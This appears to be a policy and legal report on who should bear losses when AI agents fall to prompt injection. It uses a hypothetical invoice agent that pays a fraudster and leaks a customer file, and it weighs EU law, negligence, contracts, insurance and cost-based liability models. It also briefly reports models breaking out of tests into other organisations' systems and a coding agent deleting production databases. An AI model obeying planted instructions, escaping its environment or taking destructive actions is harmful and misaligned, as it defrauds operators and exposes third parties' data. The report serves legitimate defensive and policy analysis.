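The EU AI Act regulates AI systems before anything goes wrong and does not itself give victims a right to compensation. Its main cybersecurity duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or lenders use to assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is not in that category. If the kitchen company also let its agent rank job applications, that use would normally be high-risk, and a planted instruction in a CV could then raise a compliance problem under the Act.

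Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must make it resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which describes prompt injection well, though it does not use that term. The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the Act does not require a filter that catches everything. The provider must also build in automatic event logging, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents.

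The deployer, which this report calls the operator, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for itself is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

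Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, the kitchen company has another year before the duties would apply to its ranking of job applicants.

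Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. They must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. That last duty mainly covers theft and tampering, so it probably doesn't require developers to protect every inbox that a customer connects.

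The Act can still influence a compensation claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, could lead to the same presumption. That law's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and its main security requirements follow in December 2027.

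Neither law compensates people for a fraudulent payment. The Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. Stanciuc reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

### Ms Keller's claim for the leak

Data protection law gives Ms Keller her best claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires both the company that decides how to use personal data (the controller) and any company that handles it on the controller's behalf (a processor) to secure that data appropriately. They must consider the risks, the cost and the state of the art. The kitchen company is the controller, and the platform is normally a processor. The model developer may also be a processor if it receives the data. If it only trained the model, it probably has no GDPR duty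 to her in this incident.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, after hackers published millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the data controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it does not escape liability merely because a third party carried out the attack. The court also held that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage.

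So the kitchen company would have to justify its safeguards, and having bought a well-known detector would be a weak justification. A judge might ask why an agent that pays timber invoices could open customers' files and email them to strangers. If the agent had to check that deliveries matched orders, it would have needed only the order numbers.

Ms Keller's claim against the platform is weaker. A processor is liable only if it breached its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. She would find it hard to show a breach if the platform's systems worked as described and the kitchen company had never connected its incoming invoices to the platform's filter. She would have a better case if the platform had agreed to screen the invoices and its filter had been switched off by mistake. If the controller and the processor are both responsible for the same damage,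 she can claim the full amount from either.

Damages can be small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be enough for merely losing control of data scraped from Facebook. Ms Keller could ask for more, plus the cost of changing her locks, because a criminal now knows when her house will be empty. If the agent had leaked 500 files, claims of €100 each would total €50,000, more than the stolen payment.

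The kitchen company must also report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To meet that deadline, the company has to know what left the system, and the victims of a leak like EchoLeak might have had no log that showed it. Because the risk to Ms Keller is high, the company must tell her as well. The maximum fine for inadequate security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

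### Negligence when everyone knows that filters fail

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Canada, Ms Keller could consider suing for negligence, but duty, breach and causation each raise a different difficulty.

Duty is often the first obstacle to a negligence claim, because common-law courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's crimes, or for purely financial losses, unless the two had a special relationship. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), England's High Court rejected a customer's negligence claim against an electronics retailer that hackers had attacked, seeing no need for a duty of care where data protection law already imposed one. By contrast, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v UPMC* (2018) that an employer that collected its staff's data had to use reasonable care in storing it. Neither case would give Ms Keller an easy claim against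 a model developer that had never dealt with her.

If a duty exists, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is lower than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Courts rarely calculate the numbers, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, the comparison has to use only the part it removes.

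Suppose the kitchen company operates in the United States and has a 2% chance each year of an injection that leaks its customers' files and does those customers $100,000 of harm in total. The expected harm is $2,000 a year. Cutting off the agent's access to the files takes an engineer a day, costs $600 and removes almost all of the risk. A detector that stops half of the attacks reduces the expected harm by $1,000 a year. But if it raises 100 false alarms a month, and each takes three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, it costs $2,400 a year. On these invented figures, the company would be negligent if it left the files accessible, but not if it went without a detector. If the chance of an attack were 5%, the detector would also be worth its cost.

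A filter's known limits would help an operator defend itself if it had otherwise acted sensibly, but would count against it if it had relied on the filter alone. AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all warn customers that filtering is not enough, so an operator can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a missed attack.

Showing that other companies do the same is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time. Hand, who also wrote that judgment, reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The earlier survey of 30 agent products found that many suppliers document no defence against injection, and a judge could conclude that current practice is too lax.

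To prove causation, Ms Keller must show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the leak. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o mini, PIGuard prevented about 47% of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have worked. If that were the only evidence, a claim based on the missing detector would narrowly fail. A rule that blocked mail to unknown addresses, however, would certainly have stopped the file. The invoice would be better evidence about the detector if it still existed, because an expert could test whether the detector flagged it. Operators that keep the original text their agents read therefore preserve evidence that may help or hurt them.

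If the company sued the platform for negligence to recover its own €40,000, the platform would point to precautions the company could have taken, such as phoning the supplier about the new bank details. A court may reduce the compensation for that reason, and may well find that the platform owed no duty beyond the contract.

### Can a company blame its AI system?

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had said that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow this, and it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care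 to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Schneier (2026) concludes in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, as it would a human employee. *Moffatt* supports this but is a weak precedent for prompt injection. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved no attacker, and the airline had given false information directly to a customer who relied on it. If a planted instruction made a shop's chatbot offer a false discount, the case would be close to *Moffatt*. Ms Keller's case is less close because she never relied on anything the kitchen company's agent told her.

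California put the principle into statute with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. The law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It leaves other defences in place, including arguments about foreseeability, causation and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian court, the kitchen company could not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that a criminal caused the loss and that its own precautions were reasonable. Most defendants in an injection case would want to make those arguments anyway.

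Suppliers may also be sued directly. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of personnel software. A court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted on behalf of the employers using it, without deciding whether Workday was liable. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, on the theory that an AI product can be defective or lack adequate safeguards.

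Regulators have taken a position similar to Schneier's. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. In March the Competition and Markets Authority told British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's dealings with their customers just as they would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. These statements indicate how the regulators will approach complaints, but they do not settle how a court would divide a loss between an operator and its suppliers.

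No court is known to have decided who must pay for a loss caused by prompt injection. The closest decisions concern false statements, ordinary hacking and discrimination. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, also found no clear answer for harm caused without an attacker, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. An injection case should be somewhat easier to decide, since the attack is well known and someone chose to let the agent read outside text.

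### How contracts move the loss

Whether the kitchen company can recover its €40,000 will depend mostly on its contracts. AWS's documentation makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. Under its standard customer agreement, AWS provides the service "as is", excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its remaining liability at what the customer paid for the relevant service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms also cap liability based on 12 months of fees.

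Suppose the kitchen company had paid its platform €1,200 over the past year. Under such a cap, it could recover at most 3% of the stolen money, and only after proving that the platform had broken the contract. That would be difficult if the platform had never promised to catch injections. The cap depends on how much the customer spends, not on how much damage its agent can do. A small company whose agent makes a few large payments is therefore in a worse position than one whose agent answers thousands of harmless questions.

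Indemnities can make the operator's position even worse. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. AWS's agreement makes the customer indemnify AWS against third-party claims over the customer's use of the service. Under such terms, if Ms Keller sued the platform, the platform could ask the kitchen company to pay for its defence and any compensation. Suppliers give indemnities too, but for AI services these mainly cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, not claims over stolen payments.

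Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches or a promise to run a particular safeguard. A specific promise, such as "the supplier will screen every tool output and keep the results for a year", would help an operator more than a general promise of reasonable security. If the supplier then left the filter off, the operator could point to a clear breach of contract, although the cap might still limit what it recovered.

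Contracts that allocate liability between companies have little effect on outsiders. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers write that such allocations "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a party that controlled the agent in practice. The Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a liability cap in an assistant's terms of use would not reduce what the family could claim for its photographs. Nor can a contract between the kitchen company and its platform remove Ms Keller's rights under the GDPR.

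Courts will not enforce some exclusions of liability, even between businesses. English law does not let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it generally requires other exclusions of liability for negligence to be reasonable, although some international contracts are exempt. California does not enforce terms that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A German court can strike out standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other side. If German law governs the contract, the kitchen company could use this rule to argue against a very low cap, but many platform agreements choose the law of the supplier's home country.

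## How the remaining risk should be divided

Existing law and standard contracts usually leave the operator with most of the loss from a missed injection. Whether that is a good arrangement depends on what each party could have done beforehand. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance on agents that sets out who should do what. It divides the advice into designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and names the main audience for each part.

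| Subject | Advice | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Rank instructions clearly and have the agent consider how far it can trust each source | Developers |
| Filtering | Check all inputs and build in injection filters | Developers and vendors |
| Filtering | Add layers of guardrails and check what tools return | Vendors and operators |
| Monitoring | Log the agent's actions by default | Developers and vendors |
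| Monitoring | Watch live agents and audit their logs | Vendors and operators |
| Accountability | State in policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk | Vendors and operators |

Amazon makes prevention the customer's job, whereas the agencies expect developers to build injection filters into the product before an operator buys it. By "developers" they mean those who build the agent, who may or may not have trained the model. The kitchen-fitting company that built its own invoice agent is both a developer and an operator, so nearly all of this advice applies to it, including advice on training that it cannot follow with a rented model. The agencies also tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors but don't suggest how to divide it.

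### Agents for low-risk tasks only

The agencies' most drastic advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that sorts public enquiries by topic would qualify, but one that pays invoices and can open customers' files would not. The agencies acknowledge that current security tests can give different results after small changes in wording, and that such weaknesses make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent reliably. If nobody can say how often attacks will succeed, it is sensible to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

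Taken literally, though, the advice rules out most of the products companies are buying. Almost any office mailbox contains something sensitive, so the advice would exclude an assistant that summarises the morning's messages. The agencies don't apply their advice consistently either. They tell organisations to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, which would seldom be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion they recommend starting with low-risk tasks, which suggests that operators may give agents riskier ones later.

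In one example, a company lets an agent handle routine purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments. The risk comes from the permissions, which the company could have narrowed without giving up the agent.

### The case for the operator

*Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on the law and economics of agents, identifies two aims for liability: compensating people who are harmed and making those who build and run agents more careful. A way of dividing liability can serve one aim well and the other badly.

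Schneier wants the law to treat an agent like an employee of whoever deploys it, mainly so that companies take care. If a company could blame a faulty AI system for its mistakes, it would have a reason besides lower wages to replace its staff with software. Applied to prompt injection, this argument implies that a company, which bears the loss when its bookkeeper falls for a fake invoice, should also bear it when an agent doing the same job is tricked.

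In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Solowey argues that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. He thinks that party is far more likely to be a securities firm using a general-purpose model than the model's developer. His example involves firms breaking financial rules, with no attacker. The argument applies well to permissions, because the operator knows which payments are normal, but less well to a model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

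Some vendors also favor this position. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks software for controlling agents. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," he said. That is true, but a vendor could still be responsible for attacks it should have caught.

The main problem with this position is that operators often cannot see what they are answering for. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found most banks unready to stop or report an AI model that misbehaves. Banks have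 regulators and security departments, so a kitchen-fitting company is unlikely to be better prepared.

Still, every operator can decline to connect an agent to its bank account. If operators bore the whole risk, some would decline, and Schneier accepts that liability could end many current uses of agents. That would be a loss only if those uses do more good than harm.

### The case for the model developer

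Only the developer can change how readily a model obeys planted text, and one improvement protects every customer. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the choice of model mattered much more than the filter. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior says the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She would also hold companies that host or deploy a model partly responsible when their choices contribute to the harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars, including Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero, who expect liability to give developers a financial reason to design safer products.

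*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes this. It compares AI to electricity and other technologies that whole economies run on. American providers of these technologies have strong protection from lawsuits over misuse. Almost any use of a general technology is foreseeable in some sense, so the paper predicts that developers would in practice be liable no matter how careful they had been. It questions whether someone who had introduced human intelligence to the world should answer for everything people have done with it since.

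That is a good objection to making developers answer for every harm, but prompt injection is a much narrower problem. Developers know about the weakness, test for it and publish how often attacks succeed. A court could ask whether a developer had done enough about this one weakness without making the developer responsible for everything its customers do. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

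In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider that becomes liable for accidents may simply raise its fees, leaving everyone's profits and investment in safety unchanged. For example, a provider that expected to pay out $1,000 a year per customer would charge each customer $1,000 more. Careful operators would then subsidise reckless ones. Competition should weaken this effect, but only if operators can switch models easily, because a provider with a more resistant model would pay out less and could undercut its rivals.

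### Liability that follows control

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a third position, under which each party would be liable when a part of the system it controls fails. The paper describes an AI system built on another company's model as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. Naming the customer as the system's owner would not make the customer responsible for layers it cannot control. On this view, Amazon's documentation could make customers responsible for their permissions but not for a fault in Amazon's own filter.

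*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that act on a person's behalf at a bank or an online shop. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions the person had not authorised and for missing logs, the bank or shop for negligent login security, and the person for knowingly overriding a required warning. The word "knowingly" matters because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

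Control over one part of a system is of little use without information about the rest. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they will use a system for, but may not know about weaknesses that companies earlier in the supply chain have already found. The developer knows how often its model follows planted instructions, while the operator knows that the agent can pay suppliers. Neither can work out the risk alone, so each party should have to tell the others about its part of the system as well as answer for it.

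The economic argument for this position is that a party with nothing to lose has little reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes current rules for exposing the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. However, Colorado has begun to do so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the state's new law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, though only in discrimination cases.

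Injections are awkward for this approach because the filter, the model and the permissions all fail at once, so each company can blame another. Ms Keller, whose file the agent leaked, cannot find out which company is most to blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours liability based on how people and AI systems worked together, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of this cannot be obtained. A victim should therefore be able to claim the full amount from one company, most naturally the operator she dealt with, and leave the companies to divide it afterwards.

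### Insurance and compensation funds

Some attacks will succeed even if everyone takes reasonable care. Pooling these losses turns a rare $50,000 loss, which could close a small company, into a predictable yearly cost. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification, so that money is available when a victim makes a claim. A compensation fund, financed by a levy on suppliers and operators, could go further and pay people like Ms Keller without requiring them to prove fault.

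Some insurers sell cover for specific AI risks, while others are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as false output and infringement of intellectual property. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional liability insurance, and *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the same trend. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, says that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in, and that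 most companies have no policy specifically for AI.

An injection also fits badly into the existing insurance categories. An outsider planned the theft, as in a hack, but the company's own software made the payment with valid credentials, as in an accounting error. Rooprai and Saini report that insurers are still working out whether an autonomous AI system can count as a cyber attacker under traditional policies. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, asks a similar question about a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026. An operator with three policies could find that each insurer says another should cover the loss.

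Even with clear policy wording, insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% yearly chance of losing $50,000 to an injection. The insurer expects 20 claims, or $1 million, so it can cover them for about $1,000 per company plus its own costs. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 35 claims will be extremely rare. But if the companies use the same model and filter, a single injection that works on a tenth of them would produce 100 claims and cost $5 million, five times the expected yearly total.

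Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays. Insurers deal with this by making customers bear the first part of each loss and by charging careless customers more. To set those prices, they need data on which safeguards work against real attacks, which they lack. A fund that charged every company the same levy would encourage carelessness even more, because a company could remove every limit on its agent without paying more.

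### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

Solowey's argument about securities firms relies on an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. He held that accident law should do justice and also minimise the total cost of accidents, including harm, precautions and administration. If bargaining were free, everyone affected by a possible accident could agree in advance that whoever could prevent it most cheaply should do so. Because such bargaining is far too expensive in practice, courts should place the cost of the accident on that party, the "cheapest cost avoider", as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules.

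They add that the test suits cases where either party could prevent the accident alone, but gives poor results when both must take care. If the model developer had to repay every stolen dollar whatever the operator did, the operator would have no financial reason to limit payments. If the operator always bore the whole loss, the developer would have no reason, apart from its reputation, to train a more resistant model.

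Splitting every loss in fixed shares seems fair but weakens both parties' incentives. Let *c* be what a party spends on care, *d* the expected loss, which falls as either party takes more care, and *f* the party's fixed share. The party then tries to minimise

*c* + *f* × *d*,

although society would be better off if it minimised *c* + *d*. Suppose a precaution costs the operator $600 and prevents $1,000 of expected loss. It is clearly worth taking, but an operator that bears half of every loss saves only $500 and leaves it out. The developer makes the same calculation about its own precautions.

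A standard of care avoids this problem. If the only party that falls short of its standard has to pay the whole loss, skipping the $600 precaution costs that party the full $1,000. But a court has to know how much care is enough for filters and models that change every few months.

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies the same problem for computer systems. It distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes (the weakest link), or on the greatest (the best shot). The defense of a city under siege, for example, may depend on the whole length of a wall, on only its lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on only the highest one. Putting all the liability on the party with the lowest costs works in the total-effort case, but it fails in general when there is a weakest link, and the law then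 needs a standard of care.

A planted text has to get past the filter, the model and the limit on payments, so one very good defence can be enough to stop it. This favours concentrating liability on whoever can provide a good defence most cheaply. But the attacker also chooses where to plant the text. If the operator filters email but not calendar entries, the attacker will use the calendar, and the email filter won't stop the attack. That is a reason to set minimum standards for everyone who controls a channel through which text reaches the model.

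The order in which the parties act also affects reliability. In Varian's total-effort model, a party that moves first can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the other. Acting in turn never makes the system more reliable than if both had chosen at once, and may make it less reliable. Suppliers of models and platforms move first, publishing their products, defaults and terms before operators decide how much protection to add. A supplier that expects its customers to compensate for weak defaults has less reason to improve them.

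### A year of injected invoices

Suppose an operator's agent receives 100 injected texts a year. The filter catches 80, and the model obeys 1 in 20 of the rest. One attack a year therefore succeeds on average, and each success costs $50,000. With *N* injected texts, a detection rate *d*, a chance *m* that the model obeys a text it receives and a loss *L* per success, the expected yearly loss is

*N* × (1 − *d*) × *m* × *L* = 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $50,000.

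The operator considers a better filter, a more resistant model and a rule that the agent needs approval to send new payees more than $5,000 in total. The $5,000 figure is invented.

| Change | Successful attacks a year | Loss per success | Yearly loss | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Filter catches 90 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Model obeys 1 in 100 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
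| $5,000 payment limit | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| All three | 0.1 | $5,000 | $500 | $49,500 |

The payment limit saves the most, and only the operator can choose a sensible figure, though a platform can supply the software that enforces it. The limit has to apply to the total rather than to each payment, or an attacker could ask for ten payments of $5,000. A platform or a detector's maker can supply the better filter, but the operator may have to connect it. Only the developer can train a more resistant model, though the operator can switch to one if it exists and is affordable.

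The savings from each safeguard can't simply be added together, because each one leaves fewer losses for the others to prevent. Once the limit is in place, the better filter saves only $2,500 a year and the better model $4,000. The limit also affects the developer's decision about whether to retrain the model. With 1,000 operators in this position, retraining at a cost of $10 million would prevent $40 million of losses a year if none of them had a limit, but only $4 million if they all did.

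The limit works only on payments, so it doesn't justify leaving everything to operators. If the attacker wants a customer file whose loss would cost $50,000, the limit saves nothing, while the filter still saves $25,000 and the model $40,000. The operator may therefore be the cheapest avoider of a theft and the developer the cheapest avoider of a leak, even when the agent and the planted text are the same. An operator could also keep the agent away from customer files, unless the agent needs them for its work.

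Suppose attackers adapt, revising their texts until the filter catches only 30 of 100. Successful attacks then rise to 3.5 a year and the loss to $175,000, or $17,500 with the limit in place. Multiplying the rates can overstate the loss, though, because texts written to evade the filter may be less effective against the model, as Ma and colleagues found in one test.

The same figures can help divide a single loss. Suppose a platform promised to screen every invoice but left the filter off by mistake, the operator set no payment limit, and a thief took $50,000. The filter would have had an 80% chance of catching the injected text, so it would have saved $40,000 on average. The limit would have saved $45,000. With both safeguards the expected loss would have been $1,000, so $49,000 was avoidable. If the companies share that sum in the ratio 40 to 45, the platform pays about $23,100 and the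 operator about $25,900. Insurance covers the remaining $1,000, which neither company could have prevented.

If the filter had been running but missed the text, the platform would owe nothing. The operator would pay the $45,000 lost because it had no limit, and insurance would cover the other $5,000. If the developer had advertised a model that obeys 1 in 100 such texts but supplied one that obeys 1 in 20, it would owe a share too. Unlike with a fixed split, a party pays only for its own lapse under this method. A real court would have to estimate these rates from incomplete evidence, and the parties' experts would disagree about them.

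### Duties for each party

Dividing the risk this way only works if everyone knows in advance what counts as a lapse. The arguments so far support a short list of duties, and several of them overlap with the six agencies' advice.

| Party | Before the agent goes into use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Publish success rates for adaptive attacks, with the number of attempts allowed | Tell customers when a new version or a new attack changes those rates |
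| Platform | Screen all outside text unless the customer turns this off, and offer limits that the model cannot change | Log what the filter did, give customers the logs and report failures |
| Operator | Limit what the agent can read, send and pay, and test the filter on its own data | Keep logs of the agent's actions and report incidents to suppliers and victims |

Published test results could mislead operators if the tests change from one report to the next, as Anthropic's did. If the results also affected liability, developers would be tempted to train their models for the test. An outside body could reduce both problems by running the same secret attacks on every model, with the same number of attempts, and publishing how often the attacks succeeded but not their text. Operators would still learn little about their particular tools, so they could use the results to compare models but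 not to predict losses.

Safe defaults cause false alarms. A supplier could exploit this by shipping a filter that interrupts work so often that most customers turn it off, then blaming them for doing so. Turning the filter off should therefore shift the loss to the customer only if the supplier has published the filter's false-alarm rate on tool output and that rate is tolerable. A default also has to cover what happens when the filter breaks down. Constantin reports that Deliverance blocks requests if a safety check is unavailable. That is the safer choice, but it stops the customer's work whenever the filter breaks down.

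An operator that logs everything its agent reads creates a second copy of sensitive text, such as emails, that criminals could steal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret. As a compromise, operators could keep every tool call and the source of each text for a year, but keep the outside text for only 90 days unless someone reports an incident. Operators may also prefer not to keep evidence against themselves. A rule that counts missing logs against the company that should have kept them would remove that advantage.

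Permission limits prevent agents from doing some of the work operators bought them for, and users stop reading approval requests if there are too many. The duty should therefore begin with actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier or sending a customer's file to a new address. A company that adds five suppliers a month would have five extra approval requests to read each month.

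A duty to report incidents penalises companies that look for them, because an operator that searches its logs carefully will find more attacks, and may face more claims, than one that never checks. Publicising an attack before the flaw is fixed can also help other attackers. The law could let operators report in confidence to the supplier and a regulator, delay publication until after the fix, and bar courts from treating a report as an admission of fault. The reports would also give insurers the figures they now lack. But victims should hear about an attack promptly. Ms Keller, for example, needs to change her locks whether or not the supplier has repaired its filter.

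Small operators have the best case against the whole list. Suppose the kitchen-fitting company receives 2 injected texts a year instead of 100, with the other figures unchanged. Its expected loss is then $1,000 a year, so a $5,000 yearly security test on its own data would cost more than it could save. A payment limit that costs $600 a year and saves $900 would still be worthwhile, but by only $300 a year.

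Exempting small companies would leave their customers exposed, since a leaked file does Ms Keller the same harm whatever the company's size. Moving the expensive work to the platform would be better, because the platform can spread the cost of testing over thousands of customers and offer ready-made limits for common jobs such as paying invoices. A small company could count false alarms on its ordinary invoices without security expertise. It would also have to decide which suppliers and amounts are normal, but its bookkeeper already knows that.
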